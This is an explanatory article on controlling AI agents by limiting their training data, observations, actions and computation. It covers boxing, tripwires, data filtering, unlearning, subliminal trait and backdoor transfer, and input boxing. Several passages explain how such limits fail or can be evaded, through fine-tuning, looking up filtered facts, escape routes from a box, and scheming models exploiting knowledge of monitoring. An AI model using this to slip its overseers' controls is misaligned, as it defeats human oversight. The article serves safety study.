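# Limiting what an AI agent can perceive, know or do as a way to control it

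## What it means to limit an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking in observations, choosing an action and carrying it out. A limit on an agent is any deliberate restriction on its training data, observations, actions or computation. People restrict software for many reasons, such as privacy and cost. In AI safety, the purpose is to keep an agent from doing harm even when nobody can be sure what it would do without the limit.

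The idea predates current AI agents. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an extreme version, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and found that even this system would be hard to control. An agent that edits code or answers mail does much more, so it helps to look at how such a system works before asking which parts of it can be restricted.

### The agent loop

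Most agents today are built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to respond to the text it receives. The model on its own stops after one answer, but an agent keeps working on its task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build these systems, defines an agent by five operations around a task: perceiving, keeping track of state, deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. These operations must form a closed loop, in which the result of each action feeds into the next decision. By this definition, a script that forwards every invoice to the accounts department is not an agent, because it does the same thing whatever the result.

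Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can read her mail, search the company's files and send replies, and she asks it to deal with a supplier who is chasing an unpaid invoice. The assistant opens the supplier's message, which is an observation, and adds the invoice number and a rough plan to its internal state. It then chooses an action, which is to search the accounts folder. The search turns up a note that the invoice has the wrong order number. This new observation changes the plan, so the assistant asks the supplier for a corrected invoice instead of promising a payment date. When the corrected invoice arrives, the loop repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop as continuing until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of budget.

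*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts intermediate plans and short-term working memory as part of an agent's "internal state" and separates this short-lived material from the agent's standing configuration.

The model acts on the mailbox only through the ordinary software that runs its tools. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) explains that an agent uses a tool by generating text in a fixed format, with the parameters the tool needs, and then gets the tool's output back. So when the model produces a message to the supplier, its output is only a request that another program send the message.

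*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sums up the whole arrangement in five symbols:

$$\mathcal{A} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}, \pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the environment, $\mathcal{O}$ the set of possible observations, $\mathcal{M}$ the agent's internal memory, $\mathcal{T}$ its actions or tools, and $\pi$ its policy, the rule that picks the next action. At each step $t$ the agent receives only a partial observation $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$, where the perception function $\Phi$ maps the full state $S_t$ to the part that reaches the agent. For the office assistant, $S_t$ includes everything happening in the company and at its suppliers, and $O_t$ is a few emails and some search results.

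### Four places for a limit

The earliest place to limit an agent is its training data. A model's built-in knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer leaves something out of the training data, the model must get it some other way or do without it. For instance, the developer of the model behind the office assistant might remove texts about breaking into computer systems. In the notation above, this changes $\pi$, because the less knowledgeable model makes different choices in the same situation. The company that deploys the assistant usually has no say in this because it uses the model as supplied.

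A running agent draws on much more than its weights. *A Technical Taxonomy* lists recent conversations, records of earlier tool calls, and outside sources such as internal documents and databases. The company can limit the agent's observations, which narrows $\Phi$. For example, it can connect the assistant to the employee's own mailbox but not her manager's, keep the salary folder out of the search, or let the assistant open a file with one column missing.

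A limit on actions shrinks $\mathcal{T}$. The assistant might have a tool for drafting replies but none for sending them, or a sending tool that accepts only addresses inside the company. The model can only request actions, so the software around it can block some of them. This design also makes the set of actions easy to enlarge. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* notes that an agent can pick up a new tool from a description in its prompt, the text the model receives at the start of its work.

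The last place to set a limit is computation, which covers how long the loop runs and how much the agent can carry from one turn to the next. The company could stop the assistant after twenty steps per request, cap how much it reasons before each action, or wipe its notes every evening. The budget in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is such a limit, whether or not its purpose was safety.

These places overlap somewhat. Searching the files is an action, but its purpose is to bring in observations, so a company that takes away the search tool restricts both. A limit in one place can also leave a gap that only a limit in another will cover. For example, removing the hacking manuals from the training data achieves less if the assistant can look them up on the open web.

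An instruction resembles a limit but isn't one, because it leaves the agent's tools unchanged. If the employee writes "never mail anyone outside the company" into the assistant's prompt, the assistant can still send such mail, so she is relying on it to obey. If the IT department makes the sending tool reject outside addresses, the safeguard holds as long as the tool works. The two safeguards might look interchangeable on a settings page.

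### Capability control and motivation selection

The best-known vocabulary for this difference comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hires another person, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. In a commentary on this part of the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher gives the example of a house-buyer who pays someone else to do the viewing. The buyer can't tell whether the agent looked at enough houses or negotiated the best price. In what Bostrom calls the control problem, engineers are the principal and the agent is a machine they have built.

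*Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, says that watching how a machine behaves won't settle what it is after. That leaves two general approaches. Capability control means preventing harm by restricting what an AI system can do, and motivation selection means preventing it by shaping what the system wants. EA Forum's *Capability control method* draws the contrast in much the same terms. "Wants" is shorthand for the goals that the system's choices serve, and need not imply feelings or an inner life. Capability control is attractive because it should work on a system "whatever its motivations might be", as Danaher puts it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014).

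Bostrom lists four methods of capability control:

- Boxing isolates the system so that it has few channels to the outside world. The isolation can be physical, with no robotic arms and a metal enclosure to block radio waves, or informational. At the informational extreme, the system would receive typed questions and could answer only yes or no.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating with its operators serves its own goals.
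- Stunting limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. It might run on slow hardware with little memory, or receive data from a single field such as peptide chemistry.
- Tripwires are tests and detectors that lead the operators to shut the system down if it crosses some line. They can look for attempts to get out of the box, for unexpected new abilities, or for suspicious changes in the system's internal processing.

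As an example of an incentive method, Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to collect "reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that its operators release one at a time. The first token is worth 99% of all the utility the system can ever have, the second is worth 99% of what then remains, and so on. Because nearly all of its remaining utility depends on the next token, the system has little to gain from long-term schemes. Bostrom concludes that a utility-maximising system will always cooperate if defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing that token and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk. He doubts that the scheme would necessarily work, partly because the system might come to distrust the humans who hand out the tokens.

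This scheme doesn't reduce what the system can do, and it works only if the system values tokens. Danaher finds the category confusing for much the same reason and thinks it overlaps with motivation selection. A commenter on the reading-group guide offers a neater division, in which one can change what an agent does by changing its goal, changing how it works out what to do, or changing the world so that different actions serve the same goal. Incentive methods take the third approach.

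Bostrom's methods don't correspond one-to-one with the four places on the loop. Boxing restricts observations and actions. Stunting restricts computation and information, and the information might be training data or something the agent would otherwise come across while running. A tripwire restricts nothing until it is triggered. For an agent like the office assistant, boxing and stunting are the methods closest to limits, though Bostrom had a very different machine in mind.

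The book describes four forms of motivation selection. Engineers could program the right motivations in directly (direct specification), give the system a procedure for arriving at its own standards (indirect normativity), or start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent (augmentation). The fourth form, domesticity, means giving the system goals modest enough that it keeps itself to a small scale and a narrow context. This is easy to mistake for a limit on what the system can do, but a domesticated office assistant would have a tool that could mail anyone in the world and no inclination to use it beyond the task. Danaher's standard example of domesticity is the oracle, a question-answering machine that would usually be kept in a box as well, so it can be under both kinds of control at once.

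### Obedience and what resembles it

Obedience is an agent's disposition to follow its operator's instructions and stay within its authorised scope even when it could do otherwise. The operator is whoever deploys the agent and sets its tasks. The authorised scope is the actions and targets the operator has permitted for a task. It is normally much smaller than the action space, which is everything the agent can do with its tools, permissions and connections. For example, the office assistant might be authorised only to answer suppliers' questions about their invoices, but if nobody has restricted its sending tool, it can also send any file it can open to any address.

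An agent's obedience matters only for actions it can take but is not allowed to take. Limiting what the agent can do leaves fewer of these actions, and if the limit removed them all, the agent would have nothing left to refrain from. Such a complete limit is hard to arrange for email, because a tool that can send a proper reply to a supplier can also send an improper one to the same supplier.

Suppose the company tells the assistant never to let the confidential price list leave the company, and six months later the outbox shows that no outsider has received it. The assistant may have obeyed, even though it had the file, the means to send it and occasions to do so. A filter on outgoing mail may have blocked the file, so that the assistant could not have sent it. Or the assistant may have set out to send the list and failed, for example by losing track of the plan halfway or attaching the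 wrong document. This last explanation is plausible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* relays that report's finding that models are less reliable when a project involves many steps.

The outbox looks the same whichever explanation is true, though the assistant's internal records might show a failed attempt if the company keeps such records and somebody reads them. The explanations differ in how the assistant would behave under other conditions. If the filter were removed, an assistant that was merely unable to send the list might start sending it. If the assistant became more competent but kept the same goals, the plan it bungled might succeed. An obedient assistant would keep the list inside the company after either change.

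Several of these things can be true together, which makes the record harder to interpret. An obedient assistant may well work behind a filter that it would never have tried to get past. But a disobedient assistant behind the same filter might have sent exactly the same emails, so six months of good results give the company very little evidence about which kind it has. The filter is still useful, because even an assistant that means to follow the instruction can attach the price list by mistake, and the filter stops the email whatever the motive.

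The 2014 reading-group guide suggested that boxing, stunting and tripwires might only stall a superintelligence, without letting anyone use it to its full capacity, but added that this view could be too pessimistic. Limits restrict what an agent can do, and people disagree about how much safety that provides when no one knows what the agent wants.

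## Restricting what a model learns in training

Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It is the earliest limit a developer can set, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen the model's inputs and outputs, but a person with a copy of the weights can turn such screening off, and the developer can't recall the copy.

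Most of the experiments are therefore about people misusing a model, rather than what a model might do on its own. They are still relevant to agents, because an agent can't use a skill it lacks, whether a user asks it to or its own plan calls for it.

### How filtering works

The developer starts by choosing a subject to exclude from training. Dangerous subjects are hard to separate from useful ones because they share facts, as virology does with vaccine research. Some researchers test their methods on a harmless subject instead. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability worth measuring.

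Next, the developer has to use software to find the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents. A keyword list takes little computing power but is crude, since a news story about a hospital may use the same words as a laboratory manual. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, is more accurate but takes more computing power. Both miss some forbidden text and flag some useful text. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, which treats capability control as a goal separate from alignment, that filtering works only if it catches almost every text that contributes to the skill. They add that tracing a skill back to particular texts is still an unsolved problem.

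The developer then drops the flagged documents or blanks out the flagged passages, and may add other text to keep the total amount of training text the same. After training, the developer compares the model with an otherwise identical one that trained on everything. The tests cover neighbouring subjects and general ability as well as the forbidden subject, because a low score on the forbidden subject alone could mean that the model became worse at everything. A tougher test is to train the model a little further on forbidden text, which is called fine-tuning, and measure how fast it catches up with the other model. If the results are bad, the developer has to correct the data and pay for the training again.

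### Unlearning after training

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. It takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, it can often work even when the developer has identified only some of the relevant examples.

A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. RMU trains the model further to push its representations of forbidden text towards a random direction while keeping its representations of other text as they were. The model then does badly on the forbidden subject and roughly as well as before on other subjects.

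But the knowledge may still be in the model's weights. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability, which leaves it in the model where someone could bring it out later, from removing it. Fine-tuning helps tell the two apart, because a model that relearns a subject from very little text probably never lost it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) ran this comparison on models with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. After RMU, a model needed only 50 fine-tuning steps, using about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text, to match an unfiltered model on biology. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens. When the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model needed 350 steps. Filtering was therefore several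 times harder to undo than unlearning, although a determined person could still undo either.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a much larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which means facts from areas such as dual-use virology that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone planning a biological attack would want to know.

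O'Brien and colleagues had a larger language model extract technical terms from a collection of scientific papers on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A more lenient version sent the final stage's flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of that stage. Even with the classifier used in both stages, building and running the pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

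Much of what such filters remove is harmless. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the Deep Ignorance classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous texts, only 44% of the texts it flagged were actually hazardous.

The standard test, WMDP-Bio, uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version, the cloze test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

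| Filter | Forbidden subject, multiple choice | Forbidden subject, cloze | MMLU (general exam questions) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| More lenient in the final stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they scored nine or ten points above guessing. Some of that margin may be skill at taking tests rather than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues explain another odd multiple-choice result this way. General ability hardly suffered. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better.

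People cite this work mainly for its fine-tuning results. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on up to 305 million tokens of forbidden text over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of forbidden text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the forbidden subject.

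Still, 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than the computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. How much material an attacker would need is unknown.

The researchers also tested whether teaching the models false biology would work better than leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers to include errors, then mixed the false papers into the final training stage. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

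The models in this experiment were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests measured recall of facts. The experiment did not test whether filtering would work as well in a far more capable model, or against someone working through a real laboratory problem.

### Filtering single words and isolating knowledge

Removing a whole document wastes data if only one sentence in it is forbidden, and a model can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. They therefore labelled individual tokens as medical or not. In one version of their method, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced those tokens.

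They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one on medical text. For their largest model, document filtering was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of about 30, and replacing tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. The effect grew with model size. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

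The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to restore that knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the one trained with blanked-out tokens needed about 13 times as many tokens to restore it as one treated with RMU, which is a real advantage but far smaller than 7,000.

Labelling errors also weaken this approach. Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text helped, provided the model was large enough to learn the permitted subjects from what was left, but it also reduced performance somewhat across all subjects.

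Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the forbidden subject in a part of the network that they can later delete, instead of keeping every forbidden text away from the model. They divide the parameters into a reserved part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. Text labelled as forbidden may change only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$. While training on text labelled as harmless, they set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero so that the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text may change both parts. At the end of training, they set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently.

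This method, selective gradient masking, tolerates missed labels much better than a filter does. In one test, a small model learned from stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

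$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

With a plain filter, the leakage is 1 because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. With this method, once the reserved part of the model had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed that part.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the reserved part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. After this part was deleted, the model took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, as many as with the strictest filter. Training took around 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept because their models were orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones.

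A removable part also lets a developer produce both a restricted model and a complete one from the same training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects by giving each a small module that the developer can switch on or off when the model runs. For example, the developer could switch on the medical module for a hospital but not for the public.

These designs require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, adds new experts and trains them on the hazardous text. The original experts continue training on general text alone, and the hazardous knowledge in them fades. The developer then removes the new experts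 and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

On the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the hazardous experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Jin and colleagues then continued with 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. With the best of nine unlearning methods, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%, whereas with REX it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The comparison favors REX in one respect, because the developer reattaches the hazardous experts for this fine-tuning, so that they relearn much of the removed knowledge, and removes them again before release. Someone else who fine-tunes the released model has no such experts to reattach, so these figures don't measure how well REX would hold up in that situation.

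### Looking up the missing facts

An agent with a search tool can look up what the filter removed, as the office assistant could with the hacking manuals.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question once on its own and once with the abstract attached. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, which had been fragile under fine-tuning, worked better here because it stopped models from using the forbidden information even when the abstract supplied it. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but none of the combinations they tried withstood fine-tuning and an attached abstract together.

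O'Brien and colleagues reply that where a search tool can find the information, a person could search for it without the model's help, so the model adds little danger. This is a fair point about human misuse, but it is less reassuring about an agent that pursues a harmful plan by itself, because the agent can find the information with the tool. Rathi and Radford see a different benefit in filtering, which is that an agent that has to look up and work through an unfamiliar subject will produce a lot of visible reasoning, giving monitoring software more chances to notice what it is doing. They also acknowledge that a very capable model might need only a few examples from a search to master what the filter removed.

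Since a filtered model can work with facts it receives at run time, a developer could keep sensitive facts in a database that only trusted users can access. The developer would then have to withhold information from a running agent.

### Inferring the missing facts

A model may also infer a fact that no document in its training data states. For example, the data might include thousands of shop receipts that each show a price before and after tax but never the tax rate. A model that learns to predict the after-tax price has in some sense learned the rate, and might be able to state it when asked.

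Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference with five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned models on data that only implied a fact, then asked about the fact directly. The models could state it and use it in new tasks without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. In some cases the models succeeded after training on the examples but failed when they were given the same kind of examples in a prompt.

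*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. It also cites research in which models could describe the behaviour shown in their fine-tuning examples. A filter may therefore pass a document that is harmless by any sensible standard but still supplies part of a forbidden answer. Siddiqui and colleagues list models' ability to re-derive filtered information among the basic difficulties of controlling a model through its data.

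How much this matters in practice is less clear. Treutlein and colleagues left more realistic and safety-relevant tasks to future work, and reconstructing one hidden fact is a much smaller task than reconstructing a field of science. The Deep Ignorance models are some evidence against this concern, since any hints the filter left in their training data didn't raise their scores above chance on the cloze test. But those models were modest by today's standards, and a stronger one might infer more from the same hints.

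### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models also learn from text that other models have written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even when no reader would find the trait in the text. They called this subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest and ask for its favorite animal. After this training, the student often prefers cats. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) places this effect in a wider class in which human readers and language-model judges find at most a faint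 trace of the trait in the data. A filter for forbidden subjects would let such data through.

In the original experiments, teacher and student had to share a base model for a trait to pass between them, meaning that both had been developed from the same trained network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the same when it swapped number data between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. Qwen named cats 2.0% of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2% after. OLMo named cats 1.5% of the time before training on Qwen's numbers and 1.7% after.

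*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a reason. The teacher's preference slightly distorts its choice of numbers in a way that depends on the teacher's internal structure. Training on those numbers produces the same preference only in a student with much the same structure. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

The condition may be less strict than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that did not share their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Those experiments used base models, which had not yet been trained to be chat assistants, and this may explain some of the disagreement. For now, using a teacher from another family seems a sensible precaution, but it may not always prevent transfer.

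Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues think it is an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the model's standing instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with and in 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that the effect does not need LoRA.

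The main question for data filtering is whether models can pass on dangerous knowledge this way. In most of the experiments, they passed on simple preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists others in which they passed on capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers for some behaviour), but its example of a capability is predicting the output of a small random network, which is very different from knowing a body of facts about viruses. Rathi and Radford also cite a hopeful result from Lee and colleagues, in which a new model learned from a teacher that had undergone unlearning. The new model matched one trained only on harmless data, so the teacher's suppressed knowledge apparently wasn't passed on.

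### Knowledge and goals

Subliminal learning is hard to filter out partly because it usually transmits a preference, and filters are designed to remove knowledge. Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models were trained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful material, then given safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. A model may even need some acquaintance with bad behaviour to avoid it. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the results so far.

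Filtering training data doesn't have to make it harder to train a model to behave well. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

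The paper suggests that the better model may only have learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. In a related test, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to them. A refusal that works this way is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would refuse if it had the knowledge.

Many harmful actions require no special knowledge. Removing every text about hacking from the training data would not stop the office assistant from mailing out the confidential price list.

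Some researchers want to use filtering to influence a model's goals. Rathi and Radford mention proposals to remove stories about malicious AI, which a model might imitate, and descriptions of how researchers test and monitor models, which a scheming model could exploit. They expect their results to carry over to such material, but the only subject they removed was medicine.

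## Restricting what a running agent can perceive

An operator can withhold information from a running agent by narrowing the perception function $\Phi$, which determines what the agent observes. This doesn't require retraining the model, so even a company that uses someone else's model can do it.

### Ways to narrow an observation

The operator can degrade a sensor. For example, the operator might crop the picture from a camera over a conveyor belt to leave out the workers, or lower its resolution until their faces blur. The operator can also delay the data an agent receives. Information about prices or live computer networks loses value quickly, so an agent that sees only yesterday's data will do badly at anything that depends on speed.

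When the input is a table, the operator can remove features, which are the columns that describe each case. A lender might delete the applicants' sex before a model scores them. When the input is text, the operator can withhold whole documents, as the company does when it keeps the salary folder out of the office assistant's search. Blinding means withholding particular variables, such as how the agent's work is scored. For example, a coding agent that can't see the tests for its program will find it harder to pass them without doing the job.

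An operator can also restrict how the agent searches for information. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, discuss such restrictions in animals and robots. Someone can limit how a robot moves its sensors, which signals it sends out (a submarine might have to use only some sonar frequencies), or which path it scans. Tummala and Hartmann separate the authority to choose how to sense from the work of sensing, because a robot on a prescribed path still collects data but can't choose which data. The office assistant would be in the same position if the company attached a fixed set of files to each task instead of giving it a search box, because it could no longer look for information missing from those files.

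Taking away this choice often makes perception worse, but not always. Tummala and Hartmann cite experiments in which people generally detected smells better when they sniffed naturally than when researchers prescribed the number and timing of sniffs. But in a maze that people followed by touch, those who chose their own way did worse than those who followed a prescribed path. We can infer little about software agents from these experiments, except that the effect of such a limit depends on the task.

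### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s what a coarser observation can do to a decision-maker. Suppose an agent must choose an action $a$, and its payoff $u(a,s)$ depends on the action and on the true state $s$. The agent can't see $s$. It sees a signal $y$, which arrives with probability $\kappa(y \mid s)$. If it knows the prior probability $p(s)$ of each state and always picks the best action for the signal it gets, its expected payoff is

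$$V(\kappa) = \sum_y \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,\kappa(y \mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

Suppose the operator rounds the signal, deletes part of it or adds noise before the agent receives it. The result is a garbling of the original signal. For every prior and every payoff function, the agent's best expected payoff is no higher with the garbled signal than with the original.

This half of the theorem has a short proof. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, point out that an agent with the original signal could garble it and then act as it would have with the garbled one, so having the original can't leave it worse off. The converse is that if one signal is at least as good as another for every prior and payoff function, the second must be a garbling of the first. This is harder to prove. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions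 to Artificial Intelligence*, adds a third equivalent condition, that the agent can use the better signal to carry out every strategy it could carry out with the worse one.

This theorem is attractive for safety because it holds whatever the agent's goals are. But it applies equally to the operator's own task, so it gives no reason to expect that a limit will hurt harmful plans more than useful work. Nor does it guarantee that the limit will hurt either. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that expected utility can stay the same or decrease. It stays the same if the missing information is irrelevant or if the agent can recover it from the rest.

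The theorem is also about the best achievable result. A real language model may do better with fewer documents if the ones removed were distracting. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states the theorem for problems with a single player. When there are several players, extra information can hurt the player who has it, because the others may behave differently towards someone they know to be well informed.

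Where the coarsening happens also matters. Rauh and colleagues give an example where blurring the state before a noisy sensor reads it makes the agent do better. Their numbers fit this story. A room is empty with probability 3/8, contains a cat with probability 3/8 and contains a burglar with probability 1/4. A lamp stays off when the room is empty, lights up two-thirds of the time when there is a cat, and always lights up when there is a burglar. The agent scores a point for correctly answering "cat" or "burglar", and nothing if the room is empty. When the lamp is lit, a cat and a burglar are equally likely. When it is off, the room is probably empty. The best expected score with this sensor is 3/8.

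Then something in front of the sensor mixes up cats and empty rooms, so the lamp lights a third of the time for either. The lamp now carries less information about the room overall. But a lit lamp is now stronger evidence of a burglar, an unlit one makes a cat more likely than before, and the expected score rises to 1/2. An operator who wants Blackwell's guarantee should therefore coarsen a sensor's output rather than its input.

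### Input boxing

Input boxing would contain an AI system by limiting the information it receives, whereas most discussions of boxing are about what the system sends out. Supporters of input boxing hope for a bound that holds no matter how intelligent the system is.

The argument starts from the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. In its popular form, the theorem is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The theorem has drawn much criticism, and John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more careful version. In his version, an optimal controller with no unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's variables and then bases its actions on them. If that is right, an agent without the information to reconstruct its surroundings can't control them optimally.

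An agent could get this information from what it starts with (including its training data), from its sensors, or by reasoning. The argument assumes that the agent reasons perfectly and extracts everything possible from the other two sources, so the bound won't fail just because the agent is cleverer than expected.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, supply the bound. They measure the uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits. Controlling a system reduces its entropy, as when a thermostat makes the temperature of a room more predictable. In symbols, their result is

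$$\Delta H_{\text{feedback}} \le \Delta H_{\text{no feedback}} + I$$

where each $\Delta H$ is the greatest possible reduction in entropy and $I$ is the number of bits the controller gathers about the system. Each bit of observation allows at most one bit of reduction beyond what the controller could have managed blind.

Input boxing turns this into a budget. Let $C$ be the information the agent starts with, $i(t)$ the rate at which it takes in more and $o(t)$ the rate at which it uses information up. At time $T$ it has

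$$I_T = C + \int_0^T \big(i(t) - o(t)\big)\,dt$$

If the easiest way out of the box requires $I_X$ bits of information about the outside world, the agent stays boxed as long as $I_T < I_X$, a condition that doesn't include the agent's intelligence.

This condition is hard to satisfy. The operator has to account for all the information that reaches the agent, and even a crude camera can pick up traces of nearby voices, magnetic fields and background radiation. The operator also has to know $I_X$, which depends on the least demanding escape route, even if nobody has thought of it. $C$ is very large for an agent built on a language model, because the model was trained on much of what people have written about people and computers. Filtering the training data could remove some of that information, but probably not enough to leave the agent ignorant of the world in general. Subtracting the information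 an agent has used is also questionable, because an agent that has entered a password still knows it.

Passwords are another problem for input boxing, because a short password can unlock a long message. Wentworth once conjectured that observing $N$ additional bits lets a system do at most $N$ additional bits of optimisation, but then concluded that this was false for that reason. Supporters of input boxing reply that the password is valuable only because it leads to more information, which a boxed agent wouldn't get. This reply works if the box also controls what the agent learns after it acts, which is a lot harder than controlling what it knows at the start.

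In a more modest version, an operator could withhold only the information that would help with dangerous plans, such as how the agent's actions would affect the machines outside the box. This would interfere much less with the agent's work but lose the mathematical guarantee. Testers could also use an input box briefly to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model while containing the consequences.

### A lock with 1,024 settings

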